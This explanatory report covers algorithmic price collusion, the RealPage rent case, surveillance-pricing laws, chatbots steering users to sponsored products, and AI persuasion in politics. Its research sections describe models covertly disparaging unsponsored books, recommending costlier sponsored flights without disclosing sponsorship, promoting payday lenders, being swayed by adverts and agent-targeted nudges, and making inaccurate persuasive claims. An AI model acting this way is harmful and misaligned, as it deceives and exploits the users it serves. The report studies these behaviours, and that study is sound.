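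An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues reports that adopting the software raised margins (the pump price minus the station's costs) by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did.

The stations without competitors are the most informative comparison. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have raised theirs too. Margins rose only when both competing stations adopted the software, which also fits the kettle example, where keeping the price high is profitable only if the other shop does the same. This is the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition.

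The pump price rose by much less than 28%. If a station had a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin would add just over 2 cents to the price. The study doesn't show how the software kept margins up. The programs may have learned separately that price cuts are unprofitable, or stations may have bought software from the same supplier. The software dates from around 2017, so the study also can't show what language models would do. Some firms, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues.

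### The RealPage rent case

RealPage, a Texas company, sold landlords software that recommended rents. Prosecutors alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and enabled them to compete less and charge more, ProPublica reported. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords in three of the state's metropolitan areas used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments.

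In the simulated markets, each agent had access only to public prices and its own results. RealPage was more like a consultant who sees every landlord's books and advises them all. Such an arrangement doesn't need a learning algorithm, though software makes it quick and cheap to run across thousands of buildings.

The US Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. It requires RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents, stop training its models on data from active leases, and remove or redesign features that limit price decreases (Real Estate News, 2025). The settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

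Renters had meanwhile sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. According to a notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court didn't decide who was right. The settlements show that the companies preferred settling to going to trial, but not how much the software raised rents or whether a court would have found it illegal.

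### Prices tailored to one shopper

A shop can charge one customer more than another without cooperating with rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls this surveillance pricing when the shop uses personal data to do it. In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings that firms selling pricing tools could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history. The findings did not cover how often shoppers paid more because of these tools.

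Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and two partners studied actual prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Nearly 400 volunteers in four cities bought identical baskets from the same stores at the same time, according to International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. At one Seattle supermarket, the same box of crackers had five different prices.

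Instacart replied that these were random A/B tests and didn't use personal data. The company ended the tests in December 2025, days after the report came out. The volunteers' receipts show that prices for the same goods differed, but not why. If the prices were random, a shopper who paid more than others for crackers might have paid less for milk. Random tests are also a good way to learn which customers will accept a higher price, so a firm could use them as a first step towards personalised pricing.

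Personalised prices can help some customers. Suppose a kettle costs a shop $10, and Ann would pay up to $40 for it and Ben up to $20. If the shop must charge one price, it earns most by charging $40, and Ben goes without. With personalised prices, Ben can buy a kettle for $20 and Ann still pays $40. But if Ben would pay up to $30, the best single price is $30, and the only effect of personalising is to raise Ann's price to $40.

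Whether this is manipulation depends on why the customer pays more. A firm exploits a weakness if it charges Ann more because data suggest that she never compares prices, and this works best if she doesn't know, but charging her more because she values the kettle more isn't manipulation in itself. Using an assistant to compare offers or bargain for her might protect her.

### What the law covers

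US competition law bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, but it doesn't ban a seller from watching its rivals' prices and deciding alone not to cut its own. A prosecutor could point to the confidential data that landlords gave RealPage, but two separate kettle-pricing programs leave no such evidence. Their instructions may not provide any either, since an innocent phrase about profitability raised prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. They quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning gives firms a reason to understand their software, but it doesn't turn independent pricing into an agreement.

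Both the Biden and second Trump administrations have made pricing algorithms an enforcement priority, according to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*. The RealPage settlement gives other firms guidance but binds only RealPage. States have gone further. The table draws on National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and, for New Jersey, Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing*.

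| State | Practice | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Common pricing software | Nobody may use it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others to adopt its prices | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Common pricing software | Landlords may not set rents with software that processes competitors' confidential data | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Personalised prices | Ban for retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must generally disclose increases | July 2027 |
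| Maryland | Personalised prices | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more | October 2026 |
| New Jersey | Personalised prices | Nobody may use personal data to vary grocery prices, and shoppers can sue | August 2027 |
| New York | Personalised prices | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm set the price using personal data | November 2025 |

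New York's legislature passed a much broader ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by early September. New York City's council approved its own ban in November by 44 votes to 5, after Seattle's in September, according to Wilkins in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

Discounts complicate all such bans. A shop can charge $40 and send $10 coupons to customers who might go elsewhere, or charge $30 and add $10 for everyone else, and the final prices are the same. New York's state bill would require shops to offer a discount uniformly to everyone eligible. Grocers object that they would drop their loyalty programmes rather than risk breaking such a rule, WXXI News reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

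These rules mostly don't cover tacit collusion by separate programs. California defines a common pricing algorithm so broadly that two shops might be using one if they rented the same language model and each gave it the other's public prices, but a court would still have to find an agreement or coercion. Bichler and colleagues recommend keeping records of pricing agents' decisions and testing whole pricing systems, including what each agent can see and which rivals it faces. Such tests could show a regulator that a system tends to keep prices high, but that finding alone wouldn't make the prices illegal.

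## Experiments with chatbots that recommend sponsored products

A seller can also leave its prices alone and pay to have an assistant recommend its goods. Sponsored steering occurs when an assistant favours a product because someone has paid for the recommendation. Some researchers have studied it by watching people shop with a chatbot that has products to promote, and others by giving models a conflict of interest and counting how often they give each answer. The results depend heavily on what the company tells the model. Instructions to sell, hints about commissions and adverts that the model only reads have different effects, and some models skew their recommendations without any of these.

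### Choosing an e-book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between about $3 and $10, and expected to receive it. The researchers' software had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. People who followed only their own taste would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

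The experiment had five conditions:

- **Search placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page with ten books on it, and the two sponsored ones came first.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed books in a row that participants could swipe through. The sponsored ones came first, but the chatbot used the catalogue's own neutral descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The display was the same, but the researchers told the model to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
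- **Persuasion with label.** The model had the same orders, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers told the model to persuade participants without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
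| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who said they had noticed steering named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who noticed nothing scored zero. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% noticed any steering, but the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time.

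Putting a book first did little because it gave readers no new reason to want it. They had their own tastes and could reach the next title with one swipe. With chat placement, readers chose the promoted books about seven percentage points more often than chance would predict, but the small lead over search placement could be random variation. The AI buyers in the simulated tool market relied on position when the sellers' descriptions looked alike, which is rarely true of novels. A paid top place might matter more for products that are nearly identical, such as phone cables.

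The effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and these instructions worked about equally well with all five models tested: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The models praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. They described the unsponsored books less favorably, with caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more common and flat, uninformative descriptions 42 points more common. Demonstrably false claims were rare.

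Talking down the alternatives predicted readers' choices better than praise did. This is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and may have used more caveats with readers who were easier to sway. But it fits what happened when the models were told to hide their intent. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, the gap in caveats shrank from 55 to 38, and the sponsored books' lead over chance fell from 41 points to 21. A firm that feared exposure might accept the smaller lead, since fewer than 15% of participants noticed anything under those instructions.

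### What the "Sponsored" label changed

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a label and a warning would weaken the persuasion. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be chance, because sampling error means the true effect might be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February. The label may help a little, but more than half of those who saw it still chose a sponsored book.

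The detection score roughly doubled, to 35.1%, which is still surprisingly low given that the books were labeled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that an openly sponsored book didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

The label had almost no effect on what the models wrote. They still praised sponsored books and cast doubt on the others, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A reader can learn from the label that someone paid to promote one book, but it doesn't help her judge whether the chatbot's doubts about the other four are justified.

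### Whether keeping the book rules out manipulation

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition, and the differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had really convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often.

This is weak evidence of conviction, because about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few people in any condition valued their choice highly. The test also misses most losses. If the chatbot steers a reader from a novel she would value at $4 to one she values at $2, she loses $2 in value but would refuse the dollar in either case. *TourMart* (2026) similarly notes that in a company's A/B test of a travel assistant, a completed booking looks the same whether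 the assistant found a better match or pushed a worse one with a higher commission.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search condition. It fell by 3.2 percentage points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each persuasion condition, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. Some may have done so simply because they disliked learning about the sponsorship, since the share also fell with chat placement, which involved no attempt to persuade.

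None of this counts strongly against calling the influence manipulation, because that depends on how the influence works, not on whether the customer is content afterwards. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so a general tendency to warn readers off unsponsored books could not reflect anything about the books. Readers took these warnings as advice because they didn't know about the instructions behind them. But not every part of the pitch was manipulative, since a true remark that a book suits someone's taste for slow mysteries gives her a reason to choose it. The labelled condition is harder to judge, because participants knew that the chatbot was promoting something.

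The result suggests that participants lost little, which isn't surprising. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so even badly steered participants ended up with a popular title. They spent none of their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. With a loan or a pension, bad steering would cost customers far more, and they would probably also check more carefully.

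### Adverts woven into ordinary answers

Many people use chatbots for advice without meaning to buy anything. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers to ordinary requests. The software identified the conversation's topic, inferred the user's interests, age group and personality from the chat, and picked a matching product for the model to mention. A user asking for holiday ideas might get a detailed plan for a trip to Japan because a travel company had paid to advertise.

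In one experiment, 179 people used a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. About half of those shown labelled adverts didn't notice any. Many people who noticed the products didn't think of them as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts, but they called the practice manipulative and intrusive when they learned about it.

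A firm that added adverts and watched its thumbs-up rate would have seen no sign of a problem, and might have concluded that customers liked the change. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone bought anything, so it can't show that the adverts worked.

### When the company only hints at what it wants

A company may give its chatbot vaguer instructions than Salvi and colleagues did, leaving the model room to put the customer first. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

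Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference.

The customer's apparent income mattered more. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time when details such as an occupation suggested that the customer was well-off, and 48.6% of the time when they suggested a poorer customer. Letting a model reason before it answered widened this gap, raising the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error.

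To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored price)

The log-odds rise as the recommendation becomes more likely. The parameter α is the model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight on the customer's loss, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. An extra $300 is 30% of a customer's wealth if she has $1,000, but only 0.15% if she has $200,000.

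Most models started with a moderate or strong tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, but did so less often when the customer's loss was relatively large. Their response to the commission was less consistent, and a typical model did little to work out how much the company would gain. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average.

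In another test the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But among the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, 21% left out its price and 65% didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that recommended sponsored flights least often, but when it mentioned one it almost never disclosed that the airline was paying. A company or regulator would therefore have to test for steering and disclosure separately.

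Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only for the customer, though few stopped altogether. But nearly every instruction about whose interests to serve made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend it more, often in over 90% of trials.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated parts of this work with 12 models and found a defence customers can use. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. The request is about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. It probably works because it is hard to recommend a flight at twice the price when the table shows both prices.

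This defence works only if the customer thinks to ask, and few of the e-book readers suspected anything. It also offers little protection when the sponsored product is itself harmful. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of relevant conversations. In the repeat tests, two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials.

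### Recommendations that differ without a sponsor

Some assistants suggest more expensive options to richer people even when nobody pays them to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested personal AI agents that could read a user's emails. Users asked identical questions, but some had emails that suggested they were wealthy. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar gaps. Compared with users the agent knew nothing about, wealthier users got recommendations for flights that cost $85 more on average, and poorer users for flights that cost $51 less.

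A human travel agent might also guess, often correctly, that a rich client prefers a direct flight. But these users hadn't asked for anything better, and they couldn't see what the chatbot would have suggested to someone else. The effect resembles personalised pricing, but laws against that would probably not cover it, because each flight costs the same for everyone and only the recommendation changes.

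Models may also favour particular companies. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes a study in which seven models that write computer code systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had specified without saying so. In another study, models ranked AI products from their own developer about 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified, a small bias that could have arisen without anyone intending it. The review found only two studies of commercial or brand bias in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering.

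These findings mean that an auditor who sees a chatbot recommend an expensive flight can't infer that an airline paid for the recommendation. The auditor would have to compare the same model's answers with and without the sponsor.

### When a model merely reads an advert

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai made that comparison for prescription drugs in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cases from 33 medical scenarios. In some trials, a clearly labelled advert for a real drug came immediately before the case. The advert described the drug but, according to Inc. Russia, included no instruction to recommend it.

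When the models had to choose one of four named drugs, they picked the advertised one 47.6% of the time with the advert and 35.0% without it, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). In four combinations of model and scenario, the advert raised the rate from 0% to 100%. The rate did not clearly change when the advert promoted a supplement or a drug that was a poor choice for the patient.

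So the adverts mattered mainly where several treatments were reasonable, and in those cases a doctor checking the answer would find nothing wrong. The patient might still pay more, since a heavily advertised drug can cost much more than an equally good generic. The researchers didn't measure costs, prescriptions or patients' health.

The models' written answers also repeated the advertisers' arguments. Answers that chose the advertised drug contained 52.7% of the advert's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Only 29.9% of the answers that chose the advertised drug disclosed the advert. Some of the advert's claims may have been true and relevant, but a patient who doesn't know about the advert can't tell that the advice partly repeats it.

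The size of the effect differed greatly between developers. Inc. Russia reports that in a preliminary version of the study, adverts raised the choice of the advertised drug by 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's. Language models evidently need not be swayed by adverts, and developers could test for this before launch by comparing answers with and without them.

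The danger also depends on whether the advert is part of the model's input. An audit of ChatGPT found that it showed adverts below the answer, separate from the generated text. An advert that the company adds only after the model finishes writing cannot affect that answer. The Mount Sinai result applies more directly to assistants that read web pages, product listings or other material that may contain advertising.

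### Adverts aimed at AI agents

AI agents that shop or search for people read a lot of such material, and sellers can write it with agents in mind. When *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to product listings, the models' accuracy in choosing products fell by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operated websites as a person would, and found that nudges designed for people also worked on them. Additional reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't make the agents immune.

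In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed public servers to learn how common adverts for agents are outside the laboratory. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools, such as a hotel search. In November 2026 the researchers examined 101,363 open servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. When they sent test queries, 226 of these servers returned adverts. The true number is probably higher, because many other servers require a login.

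Most of the adverts whose source the researchers could identify came from the server's own operator. The most common kind was a link that earns the operator a commission if someone buys. Such a link doesn't always steer the user, since the operator might have returned the same hotel without a commission. Clearly sponsored items, which can change what the agent sees first, came from only nine servers. The set of adverts often changed when a query changed from a general question to one about buying.

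Only 9.3% of the adverts carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid where they led. More labels wouldn't necessarily help the person using the agent. Someone browsing a web page sees the label directly, but an agent's label goes to the model, which may leave it out of its answer. Every advert in the drug study was clearly labelled, but most of the models' written answers didn't mention the label.

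## Evidence on AI influence over public opinion and policy

A chatbot that can persuade people to choose a sponsored novel might also persuade them to vote for a candidate, and a company facing an expensive new law might value that more than a book sale. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how much chatbots shift political opinions. There is much less evidence on whether firms use AI to steer public opinion, although AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US elections by conventional means.

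### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and varied the models' training and instructions.

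| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
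| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

A small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when its output was chosen from multiple drafts. A firm therefore doesn't need the largest model to persuade people.

Personal information helped little, which counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by exploiting each person's weaknesses. But the models knew only people's opinions and details such as their age and party, and a company with years of someone's messages would know far more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, although Hackenburg and colleagues found one in their larger experiments.

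The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

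The false claims were probably a by-product, because one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The invented details in the sales pitches that El and Zou's models wrote look like a by-product too. But a listener who changes her mind after hearing ten claims, three of them wrong, has still relied partly on errors she couldn't detect.

### Voters, debaters and canvassers

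Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a 2025 *Nature* study in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested this. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

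People who initially opposed the candidate moved most. Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of up to 10 points, The Star reported in *Studies* (2025). The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of what they wrote was accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country.

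A change in these rating points does not always change a vote. A Trump supporter who rates Harris 24 instead of 20 will still vote for Trump, while one who moves from 48 to 52 may not. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, but the two figures are in different units and can't be directly compared.

A campaign could also hire people to talk to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted opinions, compared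 with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. The AI tied with them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

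Typing to strangers favors an AI, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared text. Someone who knows the listener or talks to them in person may do better. The AI was also better at raising donations. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

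The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied, and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Any effect on a new decision to donate, about four and a half months after the first, was also too small to detect.

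### Attention in a study and in life

Participants in these experiments were paid for their time. In the 2026 study, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and hardly any voters give a campaign that much time. Most participants stayed longer than they had to, so they probably found the conversations interesting, but they were people who sign up for surveys and may be more willing than other voters to have such conversations.

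Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters, and 2,000 of them hold a full conversation that moves them by 10 points on average. If the others ignore it, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.2 points. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would leave 0.08 points here. So a chatbot can be more persuasive in conversation than a champion debater and still shift overall opinion less than a dull advert that everybody sees.

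Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Repeated conversations might prolong or strengthen any effect on opinion, but the experiments didn't test this.

An AI company can get around the problem of getting people's attention because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. It could slant the help it gives on other topics, without having to persuade anyone to start a conversation about politics.

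### Tilting an assistant that people use for other tasks

A woman writing to her local newspaper about a planned data centre might use a writing assistant whose suggestions for finishing her sentences mention new jobs more often than noise or electricity bills. Every suggestion may be true, and she would accept the ones that save her typing. Her letter would then make a case she hadn't quite meant to make, and she may come to believe it after writing it.

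Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Independent judges rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey of their own views. Those who used the assistant were more likely to favour its answer, both in their posts and in the survey.

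Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later repeated the experiment with more than 2,500 people and other social issues. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's, and most participants didn't notice the slant. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote had more influence than the same kind of arguments shown as plain text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no reliable difference.

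Influence through a writing assistant comes closer to manipulation than the debates do, because the writer thinks she is getting help with her prose, while a person arguing with a chatbot about immigration knows that immigration is the subject and can argue back. However, both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing. If the effect fades like the others, it would matter mainly if people used the assistant every day, as many do.

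Elon Musk's company xAI has changed the political answers of its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day a new version answered low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns. The New York Times, which described the episode, put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that by that July the answers to more than half had moved to the right, though some answers on social issues had moved to the left.

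A company can make such a change for every user within minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. The mixed results suggest that this control is imprecise. Musk made his complaint in public, so the case shows that an owner can slant an assistant's answers and sometimes wants to, but it is little evidence of whether others do so quietly. The newspaper's test did not measure whether Grok's users changed their minds.

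### AI-written letters to officials

Officials often judge public opinion by the letters and comments they receive. Form letters are easy to spot because they repeat the same words, but a language model can write a thousand letters that all differ. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to tell such comments from ones written by humans, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done.

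In a field experiment published in 2023, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. Legislators answered the student-written emails more often, but by less than two percentage points. The experiment shows that AI-written emails can take up legislators' time, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's position changed.

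Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages shifted ordinary readers' views on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, in experiments with 4,829 participants. Legislators are probably harder to persuade with a single letter, because they have advisers, parties and lobbyists on both sides.

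Such a campaign is manipulative because it creates the false impression that many people have written. A firm that sends a thousand complaints under a thousand names exploits the official's belief that each came from a separate person who cared enough to write. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own complaint does not deceive anyone.

### What AI companies and their investors spent on elections

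AI companies also influence policy as other industries do, by paying for campaigns, and this needn't involve using AI. Most of the money in 2026 went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US federal elections.

Two networks of these groups opposed each other. Leading the Future wanted a single set of light national rules. It received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First, which wanted stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed their independence from the groups. Some of the donors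 on Anthropic's side remained anonymous.

The adverts mostly avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future planned to focus on issues such as the economy and immigration, even if it never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The crypto industry had done the same in 2024. An advert praising a candidate's record on jobs may be entirely true, but it does not tell voters why the sponsor wants her elected. Voters can find some of the sponsor's donors in public filings, but they have no such record of the instructions behind a chatbot's answer.

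Figures published after the vote give a rough idea of the return.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The numbers come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which also notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. A group that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its adverts work. Bores, who had written New York's law on AI, lost his primary although his side in this contest spent almost twice as much. A candidate in a Montana primary blamed $877,000 of adverts for his defeat, but he lost by 30 points, and adverts rarely move votes that much.

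Both networks spent far less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, or the crypto industry's main group, which spent $166 million. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. If the industry spent its money to make the public like AI, it failed, but winning over a few dozen members of Congress may have been the more useful aim.

### Whether a firm would gain by steering opinion

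The spending shows that these donors highly value influence over AI policy, but not that they would use a chatbot to get it. Suppose a law would cost an AI company $500 million, and secretly biasing its assistant would make the law one percentage point less likely to pass. The bias would then be worth $5 million to the company and cost almost nothing to create. If exposure would cost the company $2 billion in lost customers and fines, it would profit on average only if the chance of exposure were below 0.25%.

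Real firms can't know these numbers, but the example shows how much depends on detection. A public assistant is fairly easy to test because anyone can put the same questions to it every week, as The New York Times did with Grok. A bias that appears only for certain users, or only in autocomplete suggestions, would be much harder to find. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's mistaken beliefs about economics when they had reason to think it politically biased. If a firm were caught once, its assistant might be less persuasive afterwards, even when it was telling the truth.

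Rival messages should weaken any tilt that goes undetected. In the experiments, one side had the participant's full attention, while real voters also hear from opponents, friends and the news. Vargiu and Nai make this point about their field's most striking results. The two AI networks opposed each other in the Bores race, and campaigns can answer a rival's chatbot with their own.

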